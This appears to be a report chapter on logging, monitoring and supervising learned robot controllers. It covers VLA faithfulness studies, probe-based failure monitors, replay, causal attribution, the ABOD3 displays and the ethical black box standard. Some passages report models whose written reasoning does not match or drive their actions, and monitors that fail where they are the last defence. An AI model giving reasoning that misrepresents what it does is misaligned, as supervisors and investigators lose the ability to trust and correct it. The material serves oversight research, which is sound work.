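The usual learned controller is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces motor actions. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on demonstrations of robots doing tasks.

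Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied one such model, DeepThinkVLA, in control of a simulated arm. It works in a loop:

1. An image encoder converts the camera picture into tokens, the units that the network processes. The instruction enters as text tokens.
2. The network writes a short text that names the objects in the scene and the next motion.
3. From the image, the instruction and this text, it produces a chunk of ten actions in one pass. Each action consists of seven numbers, one for each way the arm can move.
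4. The arm carries out the ten actions, and the network starts again with a new image.

Other VLA models generate actions without first generating text. VLA models also differ in how they produce actions. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each action token in a fixed list and chooses from them. π0.5 has a separate component for movement that uses flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth motion.

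Between input and output, each layer of the network adds its result to long lists of numbers called activations. A recorder can copy these numbers, but they are not a belief base, and the network may not hold anything like a belief. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a model that reliably put a can of soup into a basket, but put it on the floor after the basket was moved five centimetres to the left.

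To find out why such failures happen, researchers recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was looking at a different scene. π0.5 reproduced the movement from the first task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes. The rates for two other models were 52.1 and 57.0 per cent. The researchers also tried this on a physical arm, after moving a block 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm followed the recorded positions and closed its gripper on empty air or on whichever block was there.

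Grant and colleagues conclude that the inserted activations encode movements to fixed coordinates, with no understanding of the visible scene. The activations were inserted artificially, so the result doesn't prove that every ordinary failure has this cause. Still, an investigator who writes "the robot believed the basket was further right" may be describing a belief the robot never had.

### Inputs and outputs

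The most dependable substitute for a belief record is an exact copy of the network's inputs and outputs. For each decision, the log should contain the images after any cropping or resizing, the instruction, the joint positions and the full chunk of actions. The main drawback is the storage the images require. The log should also mark which actions in the chunk the robot carried out and link each one to the image it was based on. In DeepThinkVLA, the tenth action is based on an image taken before the first action.

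These records show the network's inputs, but not which of them affected its decision. Grant and colleagues gave the model OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. In a set of tasks where the scene revealed the goal, it still succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts, compared with 99.2 per cent with the proper instruction. In another set, where ten goals shared one scene, success fell from 98.8 to 12 per cent. A log that contains "bring Rose her water" followed by a delivery of water is therefore weak evidence that the robot followed the instruction, because it might have brought water whatever she had asked for.

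### Confidence values

A recorder can also store the network's confidence in each decision. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls this confidence calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that 80 per cent of attempts reported with 80 per cent confidence succeed. The study found models that were not calibrated and proposed two corrections. One averages the confidence over several wordings of the instruction, which requires running the network several times. The other adjusts the confidence separately for each dimension of the action, using past attempts with known outcomes.

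*CalVLA* (2026) attributes the poor calibration to training, which teaches the model to imitate demonstrated actions but does not explicitly teach it to predict whether its behaviour will succeed. The model could assign high confidence to closing the gripper because a demonstrator would do so at that point, even though the cup is out of reach. CalVLA retrains the controller on successful and failed attempts to address this. Retraining can change the robot's actions as well as its confidence, so logged confidence values mean little unless the log identifies the model version.

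Models that produce continuous movements have no action-token probabilities to store. *VLAConf* (2026) instead estimates confidence from internal features, without changing the controller. A confidence value from either source takes up only a few bytes and can help an investigator find when an attempt began to go wrong. However, it does not show why the robot acted as it did, and it measures confidence in completing the task, not in completing it safely, so a robot could be rightly confident of delivering Rose's medicine and still knock her over on the way.

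### Predicted subtasks and written reasoning

Some models write out a subtask, such as "open the cupboard", before they generate the actions for it. This text is the closest equivalent to the plan entry in a BDI log, and storing it adds almost no overhead if the model produces it anyway. But the robot may not do what the text describes. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts.

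*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in self-driving models. Before producing a trajectory, the model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "yield" or "keep lane". The table shows how often each part agreed with another across about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany. All three versions in the table began as the same model.

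| Parts compared | Initial model | Trained further for accurate trajectories | Trained for accuracy and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification and trajectory | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
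| All five consistent | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The initial model almost always justified its manoeuvre coherently, but its trajectory matched that manoeuvre only 60 per cent of the time. A recorder should therefore store a predicted subtask as a proposed plan and take the executed plan from measured movement. The percentages are approximate because another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the consistency. In a smaller sample, its ratings matched those of the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases.

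The team also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one scene, a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. The version trained for consistency responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its trajectory in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5, a leading driving model. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and about three. All the models did badly in the rare situations that an investigator is most likely to face.

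### Does the reasoning drive the action?

Even perfectly consistent reasoning may not cause an action. Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. A model could compute its trajectory in some other way and write a plausible justification alongside it. Testing whether the reasoning is faithful requires changing it and seeing whether the action changes too.

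Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts, and success always means completing the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning that the model acted on | Success |
|---|---|---|
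| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Altered to name the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Altered to name the wrong objects | Its own, based on the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| Altered to name the wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to a bad instruction, with gains on all ten tasks. This is good evidence that the text influences the arm, but the text does not fully control it. The team had predicted that success with correct reasoning would be 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, and the gap was 38 points. With a correct instruction and altered reasoning, the arm still completed the right task in about three-quarters of attempts, so anyone reading the logged reasoning for those attempts would have named the wrong object.

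The influence also depends on the task and the model. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, altering the reasoning reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which another robot model, GraspVLA, was given instructions and reasoning that did not match. The model completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2 per cent of trials and never completed the task in the instruction. A designer would have to run such a test on the robot's own model before relying on its reasoning as a record.

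A less demanding test is to interrupt the reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) made a model act after only some of its reasoning steps and measured how far the action differed from its action after the full reasoning. A large difference suggests that the action depends on the missing steps. The dependence was notably low when the model had written no reasoning, probably because its developers had built it from a model that acted without any. It was generally lower in a version that reasoned and acted in parallel, where the text could lag behind changes in the scene.

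Trinh and colleagues cite two other studies, both of language models. In one, researchers forced a wrong intermediate step into a model's reasoning, which changed its final answer. They argued that reasoning is easier to monitor when the model cannot solve the task without it. The other study found that monitors that read the model's reasoning failed on the inputs where they were the only defence left. Neither study involved a robot, and many of a robot's movements may not need any written reasoning.

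Reasoning text takes up little storage, although generating it takes time before each action. The recorder should save the text that the action stage received and the time the model wrote it. If someone or something edits the text before it reaches the action stage, as in Trinh's experiment, the original alone will not be enough to explain the movement, so the log should keep both versions.

### Reading the activations with probes

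A probe is a small formula that estimates one property from a network's activations. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate how much of a task π0.5 had left. They used 300 successful simulated runs and labelled each moment with the fraction of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Each probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds the results to a constant.

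The monitor compares this estimate with the time remaining in an average successful run. Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds the expected reading is 0.5, so a probe reading of 0.8 means the robot is 0.3 behind schedule. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor predicts failure. This requires little extra computation because the network has already computed the activations. The monitor ran between 5 and 20,000 times faster than monitoring with a separate large model.

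The probes scored 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one failed and one successful run, the monitor would rank the failed run as more suspicious roughly 78 per cent of the time. It can wrongly flag a robot that is merely slow, and it ignores one that is ahead of schedule, so a robot that quickly and smoothly fetched the wrong medicine might raise no alarm. Monitors can also do much worse on tasks outside their training data, where an earlier one that read the same activations fell from 0.904 to 0.634.

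A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the robot used it. All five VLA models that Grant and colleagues studied encoded the instruction in their activations, but four gave it less weight than vision when the scene alone revealed the goal. A log entry derived from a probe should therefore read "the activations contained the instruction", and an investigator would need an intervention to establish whether the instruction influenced the robot's behavior.

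Storing activations for later probes can take a lot of space. A network with 18 layers, 800 tokens and 2,000 numbers per token would produce about 58 megabytes per decision at two bytes per number. The average over all tokens in one layer would take only 4 kilobytes, and Bhardwaj's progress probes work with such averages. But averaging can destroy other information. When Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with a reconstruction based on averages, its success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, even though the reconstruction error was small. A designer who stores only averages therefore limits in advance what investigators can learn from the log.

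### Replay and its conditions

Replay could avoid much of this storage. If the recorder keeps the exact inputs, the model version and the random numbers, an investigator can regenerate the activations and apply probes that did not exist at the time of the accident. The investigator can also change the instruction or remove an object from the image to see whether the action changes. For a model that uses flow matching, the recorder must store either the initial random numbers or both the seed and the exact procedure that generated them.

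Rerunning the same model with the same seed may still not reproduce the decision. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites a test in which a language model answered one prompt 1,000 times at a setting that should always select the most probable token, yet produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processed requests in batches whose size changed with demand, which slightly changed the arithmetic. Software that keeps the arithmetic independent of batch size reduced the 80 answers to one. The test involved only a language model. A robot that runs its model on board, one request at a time, should avoid this problem, but a robot that sends its images to a shared server might not.

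Reproducibility also depends on the hardware and the software around the model. Trinh and colleagues got identical results when they repeated their simulations in an unchanged setup. But when they fed the model's own reasoning back through different software, the first action changed by up to 0.024, compared with 0.092 for its largest movement component. They checked only one moment, so this may not be typical. An investigator should first replay the decision several times without changing anything. Mahale calls the resulting variation the replay floor and rules out reporting any smaller effect as real.

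Replay works best for one decision at a time. If the replayed robot turns left where the original turned right, the next recorded image shows a view that it would never have had. Continuing the replay past that point requires a simulator, which introduces its own errors. Reproducing an action exactly confirms that the log is sufficient to regenerate it, but doesn't explain why the robot took it.

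### Attributing an outcome to a step

Mahale's paper, a draft dated September 2026, sets out a method for finding which step in a sequence caused an outcome. It concerns software agents that combine language models with tools. Mahale validated the method on artificial examples and did not test it on a live system or a robot. The procedure starts from a recorded run:

1. Choose one step and let the same model select its action again.
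2. Rerun the later steps.
3. Repeat this many times, average the outcomes and subtract the outcome of the recorded run.

The result depends on the random numbers used in the later steps. Mahale's main example has four steps, each with a value of 0 or 1. Step B looks something up, and step D copies B's value in 90 per cent of runs and reverses it in the rest. Steps A and C have no influence. The outcome is the average of B and D. Both were 1 in the recorded run, so the outcome was 1.

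| Step changed | Effect with new random numbers | Effect with the recorded random numbers | Effect with later actions held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B, look-up | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| C, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| D, execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, changing A also gives B a new value, so A seems as important as B. Reusing the recorded numbers removes this error. Holding the later actions fixed isolates B's direct effect of −0.25. The remaining −0.25 comes from B's effect on D.

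A result of zero still does not prove that a step had no influence. In the one run in ten where D reverses B's value, B's direct and indirect effects cancel exactly. The method also returns zero if a step always selects the same action, because selecting again gives the same result. This could easily happen with robots. DeepThinkVLA, for example, always picked the most probable token in Trinh's tests, so an investigator would have to force a different choice.

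The choice of method can also change who gets the blame. An existing rule that identifies the point at which the outcome became inevitable gave D in all 60 of Mahale's test runs. Choosing the largest effect with recorded random numbers gave B in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible, so a report has to state which question its method answers.

Mahale derives a traceability specification from these calculations. The recorder has to capture the following while the system is operating.

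| Data to save | Why the method needs it |
|---|---|
| An identifier for the run, the order of steps and the source of each step's input | To hold earlier steps fixed |
| The type of each step, such as a model call, tool call or memory read | To choose a valid way of changing it |
| Inputs and outputs, or a digital fingerprint with the content kept elsewhere | To compare the alternative with what happened |
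| The exact rule that determined the outcome, which must not itself use a model | To keep the model's variation out of the result |
| The key that generated each random number, based only on the run, step and repetition | To reuse the same randomness after a change |
| The probability of each option at the moment of choice | To keep the changed run as close as possible to the original |
| Versions of the model, software and hardware, and whether batch size affects the result | To separate the model's behaviour from replay errors |
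| Whether a tool's action is reversible or unsafe to repeat | To prevent a replay from causing harm |
| Any outside information that a tool read, and when | To rerun the step in the same circumstances |

The first four rows let an investigator reconstruct the sequence, and the other five let the investigator rerun it with a change. Further requirements cover how long to keep the record and how to join records held by different companies. Mahale considers the random-number keys the most important item to adopt early, since they require no extra resources at the design stage and nobody can add them afterwards. The probabilities require the most resources to record, and attribution is still possible without them, though less precise.

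For a robot, the conditions in the last two rows are the hardest to satisfy. An investigator cannot safely repeat a collision with Rose, and no recorder captures the full state of her flat. The method therefore seems more promising for questions about decisions inside the software, such as whether a wrong object label led to a wrong subtask, than for questions about physical contact.

### What the July 2026 framework asks for

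Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, take a broader view of the log. Their framework, published on 28 July, covers the model, the physical system, the evidence that it is safe and its management in use. It also proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0 to T5, which apply to a particular robot, task and setting. It is a survey and a proposal, with no legal force and no trial of its logging requirements. It asks logs to identify:

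- the versions of the system and model, and the hardware configuration
- the active task and relevant observations
- proposed and executed actions
- authorisation decisions and interventions
- timing and outcome

Under the framework, logs should have synchronised timestamps and record every change of control, including what information supported the transfer and whether the recipient took over. Operators should also record near misses, repeated retries and tasks that the robot completed unsafely, since these can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

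The list does not mention activations or written reasoning. Instead, Yang and colleagues want the model to submit each proposed action in a structured form listing its target, preconditions, expected effects, uncertainty and recovery options. Other software can then check the proposal without interpreting the network's internal numbers. This would give a learned controller something like the plan entries of a BDI agent. But if the network itself fills in the form, its entries need the same scrutiny as written reasoning. The recorder should keep the form with the exact inputs, the model version, the random numbers and the robot's measured movement, so that an investigator can check the entries against them.

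## Showing the robot's state to a human supervisor in real time

A live display has to reduce the robot's log to something a supervisor can take in at a glance. It succeeds if the supervisor intervenes when necessary and not otherwise. The best-developed display of a robot's plan comes from the University of Bath. Researchers there tested whether people understood what the robot was doing, which is easier to measure than whether they intervene at the right times.

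### The Instinct planner's transparency feed

The Bath group built its display around Instinct, a planner small enough to run on a hobby robot's processor. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, used it to control R5, a low-cost tracked robot that searches a space for people. R5's plan has six top-level goals, called drives. Each has a priority and a condition that activates it. From highest priority to lowest, they are:

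1. **Sleep** shuts the robot down for a fixed time to save its battery. Its priority starts very low and rises over time, and it can only begin near an obstacle, so that the robot does not become a trip hazard in the open.
2. **Protect Motors** stops the robot and signals for help if the motors draw too much current.
3. **Moving So Look** makes the robot's head scan for obstacles whenever the robot is moving.
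4. **Detect Human** responds to a heat source with movements and coloured lights, which encourage a person to move and so confirm their presence.
5. **Emergency Avoid** backs away from a nearby obstacle and turns.
6. **Roam** drives around and steers clear of obstacles further ahead.

Below each drive are smaller plan elements, down to single actions. Whenever the planner uses an element, it reports that the element ran, succeeded, failed, caused an error, is still in progress, or read a sensor. These reports make up the transparency feed. R5 sends them as text over Wi-Fi to a server, which saves them to disk. The feed includes the start time from the robot's clock, and each report includes the number of milliseconds since then, so ABOD3, the group's display software, can later line up the reports with a video.

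If the Wi-Fi connection breaks in this arrangement, the live display and the saved file can lose the same events, so the robot needs its own recorder to preserve them.

### How ABOD3 displays the plan

ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree, with the drives near the top. According to *ABOD3* (Theodorou, 2017), an element flashes when the planner calls it and glows more brightly the more often it has been called recently. It then dims over an interval that the user sets, so someone who looks away briefly can still see what the robot has just been doing. The glow can also reveal a fault in which two parts of the plan keep triggering and cancelling each other.

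A full plan has too many elements to follow, so the user can hide the lower branches. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) suggest showing some users a simple progress bar instead of the plan.

Brightness shows how often the planner has used an element, not how much it matters. Protect Motors might flash once because the robot is jammed, while Roam has been glowing for minutes. If the connection is lost, the elements would presumably dim as if the robot were idle. A supervisor's version of the display should keep serious events on the screen until someone acknowledges them and show the age of the latest data.

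### What the Bath experiments measured

Wortham and his co-authors tested ABOD3 in two experiments. In the online one, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. About half saw the video alone, and the rest saw it with ABOD3 highlighting the active drives. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) first reported this experiment as a pilot.

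The other experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol. Fifty-five adults watched the real robot for at least three minutes, with a large monitor beside the pen. The researchers switched the ABOD3 display on for some periods and off for others.

Participants then described the robot's task in their own words and explained why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher, who did not know each participant's group, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy.

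| Result | Video only | Video with ABOD3 | Robot only | Robot with ABOD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence, 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled accuracy scores in both experiments, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 online, p = 0.0013 in person). The online maximum was 6 because the researchers dropped the question about stopping, which participants had interpreted in different ways. They reworded the question and counted it in Bristol, which should have raised the maximum to 8, but the paper still gives the range as 0 to 6.

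Even with the display, many people misunderstood the robot. One participant with a technical degree thought it might be about to throw something into a bucket. ABOD3 highlighted Sleep every time R5 stood still with its lights off, but only one person who saw the online display gave this as the reason the robot stopped. The ambiguous question probably contributed, and the difficulty of watching a robot and a diagram at once may have too.

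In Bristol, 89 per cent of participants who saw the display said they understood the robot's objective, but their average score was at most 59 per cent of the maximum. *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, reports that accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any of his experiments. A supervisor may therefore feel sure of understanding the robot and still be wrong about it.

### Phones and speech as alternatives to a screen

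A monitor beside the robot is impractical in many homes and hospitals. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) moved the display to a phone with an app called ABOD3-AR. The user points the phone's camera at the robot and draws a rectangle around it. The app follows the robot in the picture and shows the robot's plan next to it. Because the screen is small, the app initially shows only the plan's high-level elements, and the user taps one to see what is beneath it. Several phones can connect to the same server.

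In a study with 45 participants, those who used the app rated R5 as more alive, lively and friendly than those who did not. Asked whether they would trust a robot like this in their home, 17 of 20 app users said yes, compared with 11 of 20 participants without it. Rotsidis and his co-authors suggest that app users could see that the robot had no audiovisual recording equipment. But one app user described it as "occasionally taking pictures", and the paper gives sample descriptions, not accuracy scores. The study did not vary the robot's reliability, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was justified.

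A robot that describes its state aloud leaves the supervisor's eyes free. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot speak about the behaviours it selected, and observers' understanding improved about as much as with the screen display. But a spoken commentary has to leave out most plan elements, and it carries a particular risk of false confidence. Wortham found that people were much more likely to report understanding a robot's behaviour on video when it talked, and he suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones.

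An operator can also ask for information. *Explain Yourself* (2018) describes a chat interface for asking about an autonomous vehicle's behaviour. The interface draws on explanations that an expert spoke during a mission. This could help a supervisor who has already noticed something odd. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* instead presents a way to describe a plan in ordinary language as the robot carries it out, including any changes to the plan.

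| Display | Suitable use | Main limitation for a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed screen | A control room, or a robot that stays in one area | Competes with the robot itself for attention |
| Augmented reality on a phone | A carer or engineer standing near the robot | Needs a free hand and a clear view of the robot |
| Spoken commentary | A person nearby whose eyes are busy | Cannot report every event, and several robots would talk over each other |
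| Chat on request | Working out the reason for an action | Useless until the supervisor thinks of a question |

### Understanding is not supervision

The Bath participants watched the robot for a few minutes and answered questions, but none of them had to stop it. A supervisor may watch for hours during which almost nothing goes wrong. Someone who could explain all six of R5's drives could still miss the moment when it heads for a staircase, and a supervisor could stop it in time without knowing why it was heading there.

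Supervision therefore needs its own measures: how many dangerous situations the supervisor catches, how quickly they catch them, and how often they interrupt a robot that was working properly. Reliable robots are harder to supervise. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

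### Current actions, reasons and projected outcomes

Many studies of supervision use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model to decide what to display. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* sets out the model's three levels, which Rose's robot might fill in like this:

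- **Level 1: goals, intentions and proposed actions.** "Taking water to Rose in the living room."
- **Level 2: the reasoning behind them.** "Rose asked for water. The hall is the shortest clear route."
- **Level 3: projected outcomes and their uncertainty.** "Arriving in 40 seconds. Rose's position is uncertain because the last sighting was 20 minutes ago."

ABOD3 mainly provides level 1, plus the sensor information that explains part of level 2. It does not predict where the robot will be in ten seconds, although that prediction is probably the most useful information for preventing a collision. The robot needs a way to generate it, such as the simulation module in Bremner's ethical robot. If a learned controller generates explanations of its movements, the display should label them as model-generated text, since the reasons they give may not have caused the movements.

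### Evidence on intervention, workload and over-reliance

Van de Merwe et al. reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. People judged the system's proposals in six experiments, supervised it and could intervene in five, and only monitored it in the other six. The results were promising overall but uneven. Only two experiments found a higher workload with more transparency, while others found no change or a reduction.

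Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators are especially relevant to the choice of display. When information about automatic activity appeared next to the plant component it concerned, operators responded faster to faults and reported less workload. In another experiment, the automation ran a whole start-up by itself and separate screens showed its past and current activities. Operators responded no better to faults, detected fewer deviations, and checked the system's information less often.

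This result comes from a power station rather than a care robot, but it suggests that an extra screen of robot activity may not help. It seems safer to show the robot's intended path and nearby people on the map or camera view the supervisor already uses. In one of the drone experiments, more transparency led operators to start evasive manoeuvres sooner, which is closer to the outcome that matters here. Most of the 17 experiments used students or other non-specialists, and some had as few as ten participants.

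More information can also make people agree with a machine too readily. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. Software recommended one, and its advice was wrong on 20 per cent of missions. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The high-transparency display added the software's calculations and the environmental factors it had considered. If the software overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph.

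In the first experiment, with 73 students, high transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 92 per cent. Participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software whether it was right or wrong. For a supervisor, the gain does not make up for this greater tendency to agree, because a supervisor's main purpose is to catch the machine's mistakes.

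Participants could also choose how much information to see. Across this experiment and a second one with 88 students, they asked for high transparency on only 41 per cent of missions, and having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. In the first experiment, it also increased their reported workload. Supervisors should therefore see the information they need to prevent harm without having to ask for it. IEEE 7001's user levels include explanations on request, which could be hidden behind a button.

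When Tatasciore and her co-authors combined the data from their studies of this task, however, higher transparency improved accuracy, shortened decisions and reduced perceived workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports these benefits, but in that study telling people how confident the automation was did not improve accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about giving a confidence score much space on a supervisor's screen.

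### Supervising several robots

The software in the 2025 study presented every decision to the students, who compared two vehicles at a time and had up to 24 or 30 seconds for each decision. A supervisor of several robots first has to notice which robot needs a decision, and that may take longer than making the decision.

If one supervisor checks 12 robots in turn for five seconds each, every robot is out of view for 55 seconds between checks. A robot moving at half a metre a second can travel 27.5 metres in that time. The system therefore needs alerts that direct the supervisor to whichever robot requires attention, because a continuous display cannot solve this problem.

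Theodorou and his co-authors suggest a single summary for a swarm, which would show averages across the machines. For care robots in different homes, averages would hide a robot in trouble. If 11 batteries are at 90 per cent and one is empty, the average is still 82.5 per cent. The overview should put the robot with the least time left for intervention at the top, and open its camera view and planned path when the supervisor selects it.

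### Designing the display from the interventions backwards

A designer should start by listing the actions the supervisor can take. Information that cannot change any of these actions belongs in the forensic log or a developer's view. For a remote supervisor of Rose's robot, the list might look like this.

| Intervention | Information the supervisor needs |
|---|---|
| Stop the robot | Its path, the people and objects in the way, the time to collision, and confirmation that it has received the command |
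| Approve or refuse a proposed action | The action, the evidence for it, the likely result, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Steer by hand | A live camera view, the delay in the picture, and who has control now |
| Send someone to the flat | Rose's last known position and its age, what the robot has already tried, and which sensors are working |

Some alert rules should rely on evidence independent of the robot, such as a door sensor, a fall bracelet or a monitor that detects when the robot's data stops arriving. Theodorou and his co-authors point out that a robot that raises an alert only when it classifies its own behaviour as abnormal may miss its own misbehaviour. Rose's robot never detected her fall, so no alert that depended on the robot detecting it could have worked.

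Each alert rule needs a precise condition, such as "a person is on the planned path and the time to collision is below 10 seconds", and a limit on false alerts. With 12 robots and two false alerts per robot per hour, the supervisor would get one every two and a half minutes and might soon start dismissing alerts unread. Designers can estimate this rate before involving supervisors by running the rule on saved logs from uneventful days.

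Researchers then have to test the display with the intended supervisors, the normal number of robots and the other work that supervisors do during a shift. They stage faults at unpredictable times and record when the danger begins, when the supervisor notices it, when the supervisor sends a command and when the robot stops. In some trials, the robot should give a misleading but plausible explanation, to see whether supervisors accept it. Other trials should contain no fault, because otherwise a supervisor who stops every robot at the slightest doubt would get a perfect score. Researchers should also run the same trials without the new display to see whether it makes any difference.

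### A worked example of intervention time

Suppose Rose has fallen in the hall. Her robot is 5 metres away and driving towards her at 0.5 metres a second, with dirty cameras that do not register her. A separate sensor in the hall can locate her. The time to collision is the distance divided by the speed:

5 m ÷ 0.5 m/s = 10 s

The supervisor prevents the collision only if four times add up to less than this:

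detection + reading + decision + stopping < time to collision

Detection runs from the start of the danger until the supervisor notices that something may be wrong, including any delay in the sensor, network and alert. Reading is the time the supervisor needs to understand the display. Decision ends when the supervisor presses the stop button, and stopping covers sending the command and braking. The values below are illustrative assumptions that a designer would replace with test results.

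| | Display without an alert | Alert, supervisor free | Alert, supervisor busy with another robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6.0 s | 2.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Reading | 3.0 s | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Decision | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Stopping | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Total | 12.0 s | 6.5 s | 11.0 s |
| Time to collision | 10.0 s | 10.0 s | 10.0 s |
| Margin | −2.0 s | 3.5 s | −1.0 s |

Without an alert, the robot hits Rose before the supervisor has pressed the button. With an alert and a free supervisor, it travels at most 3.25 metres and stops at least 1.75 metres away from her. The alert fails if the supervisor is dealing with another robot, so the number of robots per supervisor affects safety as well as staffing.

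The designer can also solve the calculation for speed. To allow for the busy supervisor and keep 2 seconds in reserve, the robot must take at least 13 seconds to cover the 5 metres, which limits it to about 0.38 metres a second. Or it could stay at 0.5 metres a second if the alert came when Rose was at least 6.5 metres away.

Average times are not good enough for this calculation, because slower supervisors would miss a deadline that the average one met. A designer might use the total time within which the robot had stopped in 95 per cent of trials, counting missed alerts as failures. The supervisor would still be too late in up to one trial in twenty.

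No display would help if Rose stepped out 1 metre in front of the robot. The robot would reach her in 2 seconds, and deciding and stopping alone take 3 seconds in this example. For such cases, the robot needs an automatic stop that uses sensors other than the dirty cameras. The display can then show the supervisor that the robot has stopped and prompt them to check whether Rose needs help.

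## Building a recorder for incident investigators

A recorder has to store data before anyone knows which of it will matter. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to work out which data a robot's recorder should store, how often, and over what period. A draft standard has since proposed which data to store and how often, and the most useful evidence on the period comes from cars.

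### The 2022 draft standard

The draft comes from RoboTIPS, a British research project in which Winfield and Jirotka developed their ethical black box. By 2022 the team had built recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. Winfield announced the draft in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), describing it as an open standard that anyone may read and use for free. He hoped that a common format would help investigators and encourage manufacturers to sell recorders that fit many kinds of robot. The draft covers only the data and their format, so a designer still has to decide on the casing, the power supply and how investigators will get the data out.

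Data should flow only from the robot's controller to the recorder. As Winfield explained on Robohub in 2021, the recorder must not interfere with the robot's operation. This rule is hard to follow if the same device also answers users' questions. For e-pucks with Wi-Fi, he expected the recorder to request data and the robot to reply with its latest. Frequent requests could slow the controller down, so it is safer for the robot to send its data unprompted.

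The draft divides the log into three types of record:

- The **meta data record** identifies the robot and whoever is responsible for it.
- The **data data record** describes the log itself. It gives the number of records stored, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the position where the next one will go.
- The **robot data records** hold what the robot sensed, decided and did. They make up almost the whole log.

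The stored position tells an investigator where to start reading a ring buffer. Suppose the buffer holds 400 robot data records and the next one will go into slot 151. Once the buffer has filled, slot 151 holds the oldest record and slot 150 the newest, so the investigator reads from slot 151 to 400, then from 1 to 150. If the data data record is damaged, the investigator has to find the starting point from the time stamps.

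Every record carries its own size and the recorder's date and time. The table shows what else a robot data record can contain.

| Status | Contents |
|---|---|
| Required | The time on the robot's own clock, which may differ from the recorder's, and a checksum, which can reveal accidental errors but offers little protection against deliberate changes |
| Optional: movement | The commanded and actual value for each motor |
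| Optional: sensors | Touch, infra-red, line-following, gyroscope, accelerometer and temperature readings, sound clips and camera images |
| Optional: decisions | A decision code, with or without a reason |
| Optional: communication | Text commands to the robot, its replies, and the Wi-Fi status |
| Optional: other | Battery level and any fields that the manufacturer defines |

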